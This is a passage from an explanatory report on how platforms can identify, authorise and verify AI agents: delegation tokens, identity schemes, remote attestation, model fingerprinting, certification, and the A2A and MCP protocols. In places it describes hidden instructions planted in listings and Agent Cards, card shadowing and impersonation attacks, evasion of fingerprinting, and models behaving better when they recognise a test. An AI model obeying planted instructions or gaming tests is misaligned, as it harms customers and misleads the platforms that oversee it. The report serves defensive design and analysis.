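A token can also list what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to review a patient's file. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as it would a doctor and gives it a video assessment that it can't watch. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text and adds a caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

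Only 21.9% of organisations give agents separate identities, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. The rest let agents use credentials made for people, so the platform can't tell whether the user or the agent placed an order, as with the browser assistant. In its October 2025 paper on identity for agentic AI, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, addresses this problem and favours "on-behalf-of" tokens that keep the user and the agent distinct.

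The OpenID Foundation's approach includes asking a person for approval through a separate channel, such as a phone prompt. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this can't keep up with the speed at which agents act. That is a serious problem for a pricing agent that changes hundreds of prices a day, but much less so for a customer who buys two concert tickets and would probably welcome the prompt.

### When one agent hands work to another

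Suppose the shopping agent passes the job to a second agent, made by another company, that specialises in finding good seats. If the first agent forwards its own token, the marketplace should refuse it because the second agent is presenting a token that belongs to the first. A marketplace that skips this check would give the second agent all of the first agent's authority and record the wrong agent as the buyer's. If the second agent uses only its own identity, the marketplace can't connect it to the customer.

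The second agent therefore needs a new token that names the customer and both agents and sets narrower terms, such as a single purchase of up to $120. Otsuka and colleagues call this narrowing "scope attenuation", which means each handover may remove permitted actions but never add them. They found that OAuth works well for one handover, from the customer to the first agent. In April 2026, no standard for verifying a chain of several handovers had yet been deployed.

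Narrowing each token separately doesn't control the total. If an agent with a $200 limit creates two helpers and gives each a $200 token, neither token is wider than the original, but together the helpers can spend $400. For an agent with limit *L* that gives its helpers limits *L*₁ to *L*ₙ and spends *s* itself, the rule has to be:

*s* + *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ ≤ *L*

The marketplace could enforce this by counting every purchase against the customer's original grant. But if the helpers shop at different sites, no single site has a record of the total. Revocation is similarly difficult because it must reach every helper, including those the customer has never heard of.

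Records of these handovers would also help investigators. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to run an influence campaign. The agent then creates many others, each targeting one person. If each new agent's ID links back to the original agent, an investigator who catches one of them can trace the others. But a single intermediate agent that keeps no records can make this impossible. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical swarm in which Claude starts 17 instances of itself and also uses models from other companies and open-source systems of unknown origin.

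Agents in a chain also have to check each other. In another of South and colleagues' examples, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent. Unless each can verify whom the other represents, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer could reject genuine ones out of suspicion.

Standards work on delegation chains is at an early stage. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes IETF proposals for binding identity, authorisation and delegation together across several agents. According to Flanagan, the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents. Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know about a subagent. The marketplace might need only proof of the subagent's authority and a way to stop it. A complete history of the task would give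 the marketplace much more information about the customer than it needs for the sale.

### "Know your agent" schemes and company credentials

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. Several companies and organisations now offer analogous "know your agent" schemes. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated one such framework in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which has since renamed it Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS).

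KYA-OS combines two existing standards, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a name linked to cryptographic keys that its holder controls, and it needs no central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder, such as "this agent may buy tickets for this customer". A platform can check the credential without a prior arrangement with the issuer, but it still has to decide whether to trust that issuer.

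The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels of conformance:

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Existing login identifiers and tokens, for immediate use |
| 2 | Full checks of decentralised identifiers, delegation by credential, and revocation |
| 3 | Management of agents from creation to retirement, and audit records that nobody can alter |

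Revocation support begins at level 2, so the marketplace can't tell from the label "KYA-OS" alone whether it will find out about a cancelled delegation. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which agents made purchases and the seller could verify the agent, the buyer and the permission, but it gives no figures on fraud or errors.

GLEIF's proposal builds on the Legal Entity Identifier, a code for companies and other organisations that is already common in finance. The verifiable version, or vLEI, lets an organisation prove its identity cryptographically. GLEIF suggests adding "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would show what a company has authorised an agent to do. If the unknown seller on the ticket marketplace is a registered business, its pricing agent could present a mandate that traces back to the company. The marketplace would then have the legal name it needs to bill or sue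 the seller. A fan reselling two spare tickets has no company and would need some other credential.

Agents may work in groups and exist only for a short task, so GLEIF expects companies to issue and revoke these credentials often, sometimes "on the fly". It acknowledges that this may be hard for systems that need a third party to issue or confirm something at every step. A company could avoid much of the delay by signing mandates for its own agents, with an outside body vouching only for the company. GLEIF's paper presents pilot concepts for supplier payments and buying data, but no results from wide use.

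The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity but has not supplied a common format. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre has five focus areas but no implementation guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Commercial products use incompatible credentials and rely on different issuers. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity frameworks would be effective or practical at scale. The demonstrations and pilot designs from KYA-OS and GLEIF do not yet settle either question.

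### One abusive user behind a shared agent

In the meantime, a platform may have to deal with a shared agent that presents no delegation token. Cloudflare addressed this case in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper by Bryan Becker published on 5 November 2026. It deals mainly with agents hosted away from the user's device, such as Meta's Muse. In Rijo's summary, the paper argues that websites have met such intermediaries before (VPNs and cloud browsers) and could block them and ask users to switch them off. A site can't do that once most of its visitors come through agents.

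Becker proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A marketplace should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a customer who comes through an agent, just as it would one who visits directly. Becker also wants the agent and its operator to be accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could". For example, a person can't monitor every concert listed on a site around the clock.

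The principle covers more than abuse. Becker's list of 14 problems also includes agents reading articles without anyone seeing an advertisement. A site has a strong case for knowing which customer keeps abandoning reservations, but a weaker claim to that customer's attention. Cloudflare also sells the controls it recommends. The paper defines four levels of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but it doesn't name the coalition's members.

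One of the controls is the Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. When someone logs in to a protected site, Cloudflare runs the username through a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled code and always gives the same code for the same input. The code is specific to that site. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the company doesn't log or store the username itself as part of this service. The site can use the codes to see which accounts are most active or where an account logs in from, and can write rules that apply to a single code.

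The marketplace could suspend an abusive customer's account in its own system, but a rule on the code lets Cloudflare's filter block the customer's requests before they reach the site. The feature is optional, and Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes it as an early-access product for large customers.

The code requires a login, because an agent that browses as a guest has no username to hash. Without one, the marketplace must again judge the agent as a whole. The abusive customer can also open a new account and get a new code. Lee argues that having to keep creating believable accounts slows attackers down, especially if the site also checks for throwaway email addresses. How much it slows them depends on how easy it is to open an account on the marketplace.

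Platforms also need to keep monitoring operators after admitting their agents. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced a system that continually checks whether the bots on its verified list obey robots.txt and slow down when a site signals that they are sending too many requests.

### The privacy objection

The same links that help a platform find an abusive user could help companies track everyone else. Flanagan lists tasks a person might give an agent, such as managing a medical condition, looking for affordable housing, or finding new work without current clients knowing. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline sites, while a record of an agent's instructions could show that the traveller has a particular illness, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If each site receives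 the same identifier, anyone who combines the sites' records can piece these details together.

If sites demanded a verified principal from every agent, people would also lose some of the anonymity they have now, such as being able to compare ticket prices without giving a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that IDs could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

One reply is to give a person a different pseudonym at every site. In general form:

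pseudonym = *F*(secret key for this site, username)

Here *F* is a keyed hash function. The same customer might appear as `7c1e...` at the ticket marketplace and `e90b...` at a pharmacy, and the two businesses couldn't match the codes without the keys. The keys are needed because usernames are often email addresses, and anyone could run a list of known addresses through a plain hash and look for matches. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID follows the per-site approach, but sites and users have to trust Cloudflare, which produces the codes.

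Account pseudonyms don't stop two sites from linking a customer in other ways. The sites can easily match a customer who gives both of them the same card number or delivery address. They can also easily match someone who runs an agent at home and signs all its requests from a personal web address, because that address works much like a tracking cookie. Users of a large company's agent are harder to match this way because they all share one signing address.

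Another reply is selective disclosure, in which each party sees only the facts it needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity, and that a platform could learn whether an agent's instructions contain an attempt to defeat its safeguards without reading the rest. South and colleagues would give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so it couldn't use information from work documents to fill in a personal form. Flanagan notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. However, Chan and colleagues warn that once a platform receives a name, it may be hard to stop the platform from passing it on.

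Cloudflare has also proposed anonymous credentials that would let a site limit or block one user of a shared agent without identifying that user. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes PACT, a system in which a site that knows a user can vouch for them anonymously to other sites.

These methods partly address the objection, but they reduce accountability. If a person has a different pseudonym on each site, a rival site can't recognize someone the marketplace has banned. If nobody in the chain knows a user's name, nobody can bill them after a card payment fails. The marketplace could set its requirements according to the stakes. It could require nothing from an agent that looks at prices, a per-site pseudonym from one that reserves seats, and proof of legal identity from a business that sells hundreds of tickets.

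### A stolen token and a front company

Suppose a thief copies the customer's delegation token from a badly protected log. If the marketplace accepts the token from whoever presents it, the thief can buy tickets until the token expires or the customer revokes it. The token's terms limit the thief to one concert, $200 and six hours, whereas a stolen password would have exposed the whole account.

The marketplace can make the token harder to misuse by tying it to the agent's private key and requiring a fresh signature with every order, so the thief would have to steal the key as well. This doesn't help if the thief takes control of the agent through a hidden instruction or a break-in, because the real agent then signs the thief's orders. The records would lead to the customer and the operator, neither of whom chose the purchase. If the marketplace treats that link as proof of fault, it could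 charge or ban the victim. The marketplace needs a way for the customer to dispute the order, and a log from the operator that shows what the agent read just before it bought the tickets.

A front company can pass every check without stealing anything. Suppose a marketplace bans a reseller, who then registers a new company, obtains a genuine company credential and signs a mandate for a pricing agent. The company exists, the signature is valid and the agent has the authority it claims. But the credential doesn't by itself show who controls the company, and the company may have no assets worth suing for. *How to Count AIs* describes the aim as connecting AIs to human principals, but here the credential connects the agent only to a company.

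The credential still makes evasion harder, because registering a company costs more and takes longer than making a key pair, and it leaves official records. To catch the returning reseller, the marketplace would have to ask who owns and directs the company, as a bank does when a business opens an account, and compare the answers with its list of banned people. The reseller can respond by putting a friend's name on the forms.

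## Checking what an agent is running

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing the identities of AI systems, points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. For example, a registered company with a genuine credential can still run a pricing agent that somebody has tampered with. To detect this, a platform needs attestation, which is signed evidence of what the agent is running.

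A ticket marketplace might want evidence for any of four claims about an agent:

- it uses a particular version of a particular model;
- its harness and written instructions are the ones the operator declared;
- it runs on hardware that protects it from interference;
- it has passed a particular test or audit.

No single party can vouch for all four. A chip can record which program it loaded, but if that program calls a model over the internet, only the company hosting the model knows which version answered. A test result is only as reliable as the organisation that ran the test. Existing documents don't help much. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, a developer's description of a model's training data and test results, gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description.

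### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a machine prove over a network which program it has started. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected region that keeps a program and its data out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors that support this.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an IETF document that sets out common terms for remote attestation, define three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. One of their examples is a router that lets a device onto a network only if its software is in good condition. In the marketplace's case, the attester is the machine that runs the unknown seller's pricing agent, and the marketplace is the relying party. The exchange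 has five steps:

1. The seller starts the program in the protected region. As it loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The marketplace sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the challenge into a report and signs it with a key that the seller can't extract.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of a program it already knows.
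5. The verifier gives its result to the marketplace, which decides what the agent may do.

If the seller changes one line of the program, the hash will no longer match. The challenge stops the seller from replaying an old report while running something else. The checks cover the moment of launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which describes the same three checks, concludes from them only that the machine started the approved software in genuine protected hardware.

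If the program is open source, the marketplace can get the reference value by building its own copy and hashing it. If the seller keeps the program secret, the marketplace receives a validly signed hash but has no reference value to compare it with. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a workaround in which a language model inside protected hardware reads the secret code, scores it for known weaknesses and ties the score to the code's hash. The marketplace would then depend on the model's assessment of the code.

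Appraising evidence takes expertise, and a March 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it "unrealistic" to expect this of every relying party, such as a platform. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to use an outside verifier. In the passport model, the agent gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each platform it visits. In the background-check model, the platform forwards the agent's evidence to the verifier. The passport model is quicker for an agent that visits many platforms, but the result may be out of date. The background-check model can give a current result, but it lets the verifier see which platforms the agent visits.

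### Attesting to a private pricing agent

A seller may be willing to prove that its agent follows certain rules but not to reveal how it sets prices. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for this situation and tested it with OpenClaw on Amazon's servers. They split the software into a public wrapper and a private agent. The wrapper contains a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into and comes out of the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent. For each request *x* and response *r*, the signed report contains two hashes:

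*m* = Hash(wrapper)  and  *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The signed report identifies the wrapper and is tied to one particular response. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Running in protected hardware made the agent 34% slower on average. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds.

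Suppose the marketplace publishes a wrapper that stops an agent from sending buyers' names and addresses anywhere else. The seller could load its secret pricing method into this wrapper and attest to the wrapper. The marketplace would then know, without knowing who the seller was, that the wrapper was in place when the agent sent its latest price. It still wouldn't know whether the seller had any tickets. It wouldn't need attestation for a rule it can enforce on its own servers, such as a maximum price.

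Jin and colleagues warn against treating their system as proof of safety. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Because the wrapper is public, a dishonest seller can test attacks on it privately until one succeeds. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting the private part to written instructions, with no executable code.

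### What the measurement leaves out

An agent's behaviour can change even if its program doesn't. If a hidden instruction in a listing caused the pricing agent to sell every ticket for a dollar, the measurement would stay the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests to whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. To copy this, a marketplace would have to define in advance what a pricing agent normally does. Other designs check less often. The one in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), for example, checks an agent's model, tools and instructions once, on entry, and has been tested only in simulation.

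Most agents also call a model on someone else's servers. Jin and colleagues' agent used GPT-5.1 this way, so the measured code showed which service it called, but not what ran there. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but whoever checks the report must decide whether to trust that service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the risk that a hosting company runs a different model from the one it advertises. The host could run the model in protected hardware and attest to it, which recent Nvidia processors allow with little loss of speed. Users would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the host. Only the host can set this up, so the seller and the marketplace would have to wait for it to act.

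Sellers update agents often, and an agent will fail the check after any change to the measured program, even a bug fix, unless the verifier has added the new reference value. A failed check may therefore mean only that the seller has updated the agent. The verifier also has to retire old values, or it will keep approving versions with known flaws. If a host replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the check will still pass because the measured code is the same.

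Researchers also published physical attacks in 2025 that undermined some of the hardware guarantees. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that someone who has a device can attack it in several ways, so a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but not an identical one that belongs to somebody else. A marketplace therefore has less reason to trust a report from a server that the seller keeps in a back office. A report from a large cloud company's data centre is more convincing because the seller never touches the machine, but the marketplace then has to trust the cloud company too.

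### A common record for attestations

Attestation formats differ between manufacturers. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took over an open specification called TRACE, which the security company OPAQUE had developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. It puts several kinds of evidence into one signed record. The sample in *TRACE v0.1* includes these fields:

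| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `model` | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| `runtime` | Type of protected hardware and the measurement |
| `policy` | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the record of tool calls and the number of calls |
| `build_provenance` | Who built the software and how |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's result |

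The sample lists a Claude model and a hash of its weights. An operator that rents Claude over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it would need to get this hash from Anthropic. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports OPAQUE's point that even possessing the weights "does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified". The sample has no field for tests or certifications.

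Developers downloaded TRACE's reference library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks. The downloads suggest interest in the format but don't show how many platforms accept the records. Version 0.1 was a developer preview whose format could still change.

### Provider statements and model fingerprints

A hosting company could sign a statement with each answer, naming the model and version that produced it. The marketplace could then catch a seller who claimed to use a careful model but had switched to a cheap one, though not a host that lied in its statements. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that hosts provide cryptographic proofs of their computations while keeping the model secret, but hosts would have to agree to this. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many checks on hosted models need internal access that outsiders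 lack, while checks based only on a model's output are often easy to defeat.

Fingerprinting belongs to the second group. It infers the model from the agent's behaviour, so a platform can try it without anyone's cooperation. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in naming the family and size of the model behind a conversation. Instructions were harder to recognise. The best method told two sets apart about 91% of the time, but accuracy in choosing among several was just over 63%. For the pricing agent, the instructions may matter more than the model, because a seller would use them to tell it to mislead buyers.

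A marketplace mostly receives clicks and page requests from an agent, not conversation, but these can still help identify what the agent is running. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) surveys earlier work, including one method that identified which of 14 models a browsing agent was running from the actions and timings a website recorded. Another method distinguished the software frameworks around agents by their network and browser fingerprints.

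High accuracy in an experiment may not carry over to new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on how many tokens (word fragments) a service counts in a prompt. The fingerprint worked perfectly during development, but it gave a result for only half of the cases the researchers had set aside, and within those it identified only half of the related models. More broadly, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) finds that methods that use only a model's outputs are less reliable than those that inspect its weights.

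Even an accurate fingerprint can wrongly flag many agents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents use a model the marketplace has banned, and the fingerprint is right 98% of the time for both banned and permitted models. It will catch 98 of the 100 but also flag 198 of the other 9,900, so about two-thirds of the flagged agents will be using permitted models. A fingerprint match is therefore a better reason to investigate an agent than to ban it.

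Operators can also try to disguise a model. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), attackers who knew every detail of the test could evade it completely by retraining the model. When they knew only the general method, the test still detected nearly all the models. A platform that uses fingerprinting has good reason to keep its test questions secret and replace them often.

### Certification by an outside auditor

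Certification addresses the fourth claim, about tests the agent has passed. In 2025 a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its more than 50 controls cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's controls, helps to close them and then tests the agent against realistic attacks. An auditor then makes the final assessment. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the accredited auditors.

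Other firms involved in the scheme give more detail. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the British standards company audits policies and operational controls. The controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also require outside tests for harmful outputs at least every three months.

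The security executive Lenny Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He observes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and documents alone can be enough evidence for some controls. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring unsafe agents. That gives them a reason to test carefully, at least for the kinds of harm their insurance covers.

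Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that AIUC was working on an assurance certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind the widely used SOC 2 audits.

A certificate describes the agent that the auditor examined, so the marketplace also needs to know that the agent asking to trade is the same one. The certificate could include a hash of the tested program, and the agent could then use remote attestation to show that it is running that program. Each update would need a new hash and perhaps a new test.

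### Entry tests and AgentDID

A platform could also run its own tests. The marketplace might put the pricing agent in a mock market for an hour, plant a hidden instruction in one listing and see whether the agent obeyed it. This would test the agent's behavior directly, and it would work even if the agent's code were secret, whatever hardware it ran on.

But models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. A mock market with twelve listings and no genuine buyers might be easy to spot. The operator can also cheat by using a careful model during the test and a different one afterwards. A failed test is therefore more informative than a pass. The marketplace could make its tests harder to recognise by mixing them into normal trading after admission, but fake listings might then mislead real customers.

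*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that one agent should test another just before they work together, to catch agents that overstate their abilities, for instance in a self-declared Agent Card. Each agent registers a decentralised identifier on a blockchain and collects credentials from issuers. To confirm which model an agent uses, an issuer sends it a prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some models leave in their text and that anyone can detect with public information. The issuer also tries out the agent's tools and records its scores on standard benchmarks.

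When two agents meet, the verifying agent checks the other's credentials and then its current state:

1. It sends a readiness probe, such as a request to summarise a new piece of text, look up the date and compute the text's hash with named tools before a deadline.
2. It checks the hash exactly and uses a language model to judge whether the written answer agrees with the tools' results.
3. If the two agents have worked together before, each computes a hash of their shared history. Different hashes mean that one of them has lost or altered part of it.

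Xu and colleagues ran the system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, with agents based on Qwen models. Registration took about 15 seconds, and they estimated that it would cost $0.88 at average prices on the real network. Checking credentials took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The probe took about as long, and the history check took less than a second. The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs were using the system. That is quick enough for admitting an agent, but too slow to repeat before every price change if the agent makes hundreds a day.

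The paper includes a proof that an agent has a negligible chance of faking its state, but it judges readiness only by observable behaviour, so any agent that completes the probe counts as ready, whatever it is running. A seller could forward the probe to a better agent and return its answer. The watermark check has a similar weakness, because an agent could send the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use and do its real work with another. Xu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for that check. AgentDID can show that an agent is online, has working tools and remembers the conversation, but an agent that sells fake tickets could pass all of these checks.

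### The case for requiring attestation

A marketplace might require remote attestation from every agent that wants to trade. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Some harm comes from the software an agent runs, such as an outdated harness with a known flaw.
2. An operator can describe its software falsely at no cost.
3. Attestation can expose a false description.
4. Agents with approved software cause less harm than others.
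5. The harm avoided outweighs the loss of honest agents that can't attest.

The first two are hard to dispute. The third holds for a known program in protected hardware, but for a hosted model it depends on the host. Little evidence supports the fourth. Jin and colleagues measured whether their system detected tampering and how much it slowed the agent, but they did not measure whether agents that passed behaved better.

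The main objection to the fifth premise is that the rule would shut out small operators and people who run open-source agents. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for a machine with protected hardware, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw. Running continuously for a month, the protected machine would cost about $140 and the ordinary one $8. The difference would matter to a fan with two spare tickets but hardly to a business that sells hundreds. TRACE's first version mainly supports the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, so a fan who runs an agent on an old laptop might be unable to comply at any price.

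Because OpenClaw is open source, anyone can compute the reference value for a standard release, whereas a company with secret code has to persuade somebody to vouch for it. Customised agents are harder to verify, because each change to the measured code produces a hash that no verifier knows. A public wrapper around a private agent avoids much of this problem. Jin and colleagues also argue that attestation could help small, honest developers, who have no famous name to reassure customers. That is a good reason to let developers offer attestation, but a weaker reason to turn away those who can't.

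Birkholz and colleagues mention a milder option of giving reduced access to systems that can't attest. The marketplace could let any pricing agent change its owner's ticket prices, and require the attested wrapper only before giving an agent buyers' names and addresses.

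## What agent-to-agent and payment protocols check

A platform can use signed requests, credentials and attestation reports only if an agent can present them in a format the platform understands. Several open protocols now define such formats for agents that exchange tasks, use tools or make payments. These protocols also determine how much a platform learns about an agent it has not encountered before, and often much of that information is the operator's own description of the agent.

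### A2A and the Agent Card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that hand tasks to one another. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside individual apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants. Companies like these can make arrangements beforehand, so the examples are better evidence that A2A works between partners than that it works between companies with no prior arrangement.

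In A2A, a client agent sends a task and a server agent carries it out. The server agent has to provide an Agent Card, usually at a fixed path on its operator's website. Suppose a ticket marketplace's sales agent wants a quote from an unknown seller's pricing agent. It might first fetch this card, shown here in shortened form:

```
{
  "name": "SeatPricer",
  "description": "Quotes resale prices for concert tickets",
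  "version": "1.2.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Tickets Ltd",
    "url": "https://pricer.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://pricer.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "quote",
    "name": "Honest quotes",
    "description": "Quotes only for tickets the seller holds",
    "tags": ["tickets"]
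  }],
  "signatures": [{ "protected": "eyJh...", "signature": "QFdk..." }]
}
```

The seller wrote all of this. By fetching the card, the marketplace learns that pricer.example serves it and where the agent takes requests, but it can't tell whether the company exists or whether the promise about tickets is true. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of standards by Otsuka and colleagues, found that Agent Cards have this weakness in general. Operators declare their agents' abilities themselves, and no third party confirms where the model came from, how its developer trained it or whether the agent behaves as described.

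That finding comes from a review of documents, not a test of agents, but the sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* supports it. The sample describes each skill in plain text, with tags and example requests, and includes no results from an outside tester. A2A allows extensions, so somebody could define a field for certificates, but the marketplace would then have to choose which certifiers to trust.

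Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card. The operator's software puts the fields in a standard order, leaves out the signatures field and signs the rest. Signing is optional. Developers using the AG2 framework have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

A signature helps against shadowing, an attack described in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. If the marketplace already knows the trusted agent's key, it will detect the change. But a signature can also name the web address of the key that verifies it, so an attacker can sign a forged card with a new key and point to that key to make the signature valid. Ghumare therefore notes that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. Even a genuine card can carry hidden instructions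 in its skill descriptions, which the marketplace's own agent would read.

Cards are less useful to a platform when an outside agent makes the request, because A2A requires a card from the server agent but not from the client agent that contacts it. A shopping agent that contacts the marketplace over A2A reads the marketplace's card to find out which credentials the marketplace accepts, such as an API key, an OAuth token or a certificate. The agent then has to get one "out-of-band", through a process that A2A doesn't define. The marketplace must authenticate every request, but it decides for itself who can get a credential and what each holder may do.

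A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. If the shopping agent asks for seats that cost more than its customer allowed, the marketplace's agent can mark the task as needing authorisation and explain why. The shopping agent can refuse, negotiate or pass the question to its customer. Ghumare stresses that pausing a task does not grant permission, and that permission for one step does not automatically cover later ones.

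### Client registration in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. A2A joined it at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The marketplace could run an MCP server with tools for searching events, reserving seats and buying tickets. Before using these tools on a customer's behalf, an agent must identify itself to the marketplace's login server.

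MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 offers three ways to do this. An agent can use details that the two sides arranged earlier, or a web address that points to a file about itself. The third way, Dynamic Client Registration, lets an agent send its details to the login server and receive an identifier in return, but MCP now keeps it only for compatibility with older systems. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends the web address for parties with no prior relationship. The process has five steps:

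1. The shopping agent sends its customer to the marketplace's login page and gives the file's address as its identifier.
2. The customer logs in.
3. The marketplace fetches the file. It checks the format, confirms that the file gives its own address correctly, and makes sure that the return address in the agent's request is on the file's list.
4. The marketplace shows the customer a consent page with the agent's name, which it takes from the file.
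5. If the customer agrees, the agent receives a code at the return address and exchanges it for an access token.

As in Web Bot Auth, the operator identifies itself by publishing a file on its own website. The file's address stays the same on every server the agent visits, so a marketplace that bans the agent can recognise it next time. But the file doesn't have to contain a key. The sample file in MCP's documentation sets the agent's authentication method to "none", so the agent never proves it belongs to the website.

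Agents that run on a customer's own computer can be impersonated. They receive the authorization code at a "localhost" address, meaning the same computer, where other programs may be able to listen. A malicious program could give the marketplace the address of a well-known agent's file as its own. The marketplace would fetch the real file, find the localhost address on the file's list and show the customer the well-known name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that these files can't prevent such impersonation by themselves. It requires login servers to display the name of the machine that will receive the code, recommends an added warning if the file lists only localhost addresses, and allows servers to require attestation.

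Login servers can also choose to restrict which domains they accept. Under a Model Context Protocol (MCP) enhancement proposal for the web-address method, servers would keep "full control over access policies". MCP does not provide a list of trustworthy domains.

The July revision mostly clarifies existing practice. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and no fundamentally new ideas. One refinement concerns "step-up" authorisation, in which an agent asks for more permission as its task develops. The marketplace could let an agent search first and ask for the customer's approval only before buying.

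Otsuka and colleagues worry more about what happens after login. They write that an agent authenticated to an MCP server implicitly gains access to every tool on it, unless the server adds its own checks. The tools may also share the server's privileges. If the marketplace put its refund tool on the same server as its search tool, a hidden instruction in a listing might cause an authenticated agent to request an unwanted refund. A tool call has no verifiable link to the consent that justified it, so the marketplace might later struggle to show what the customer had approved.

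### The Agent Name Service

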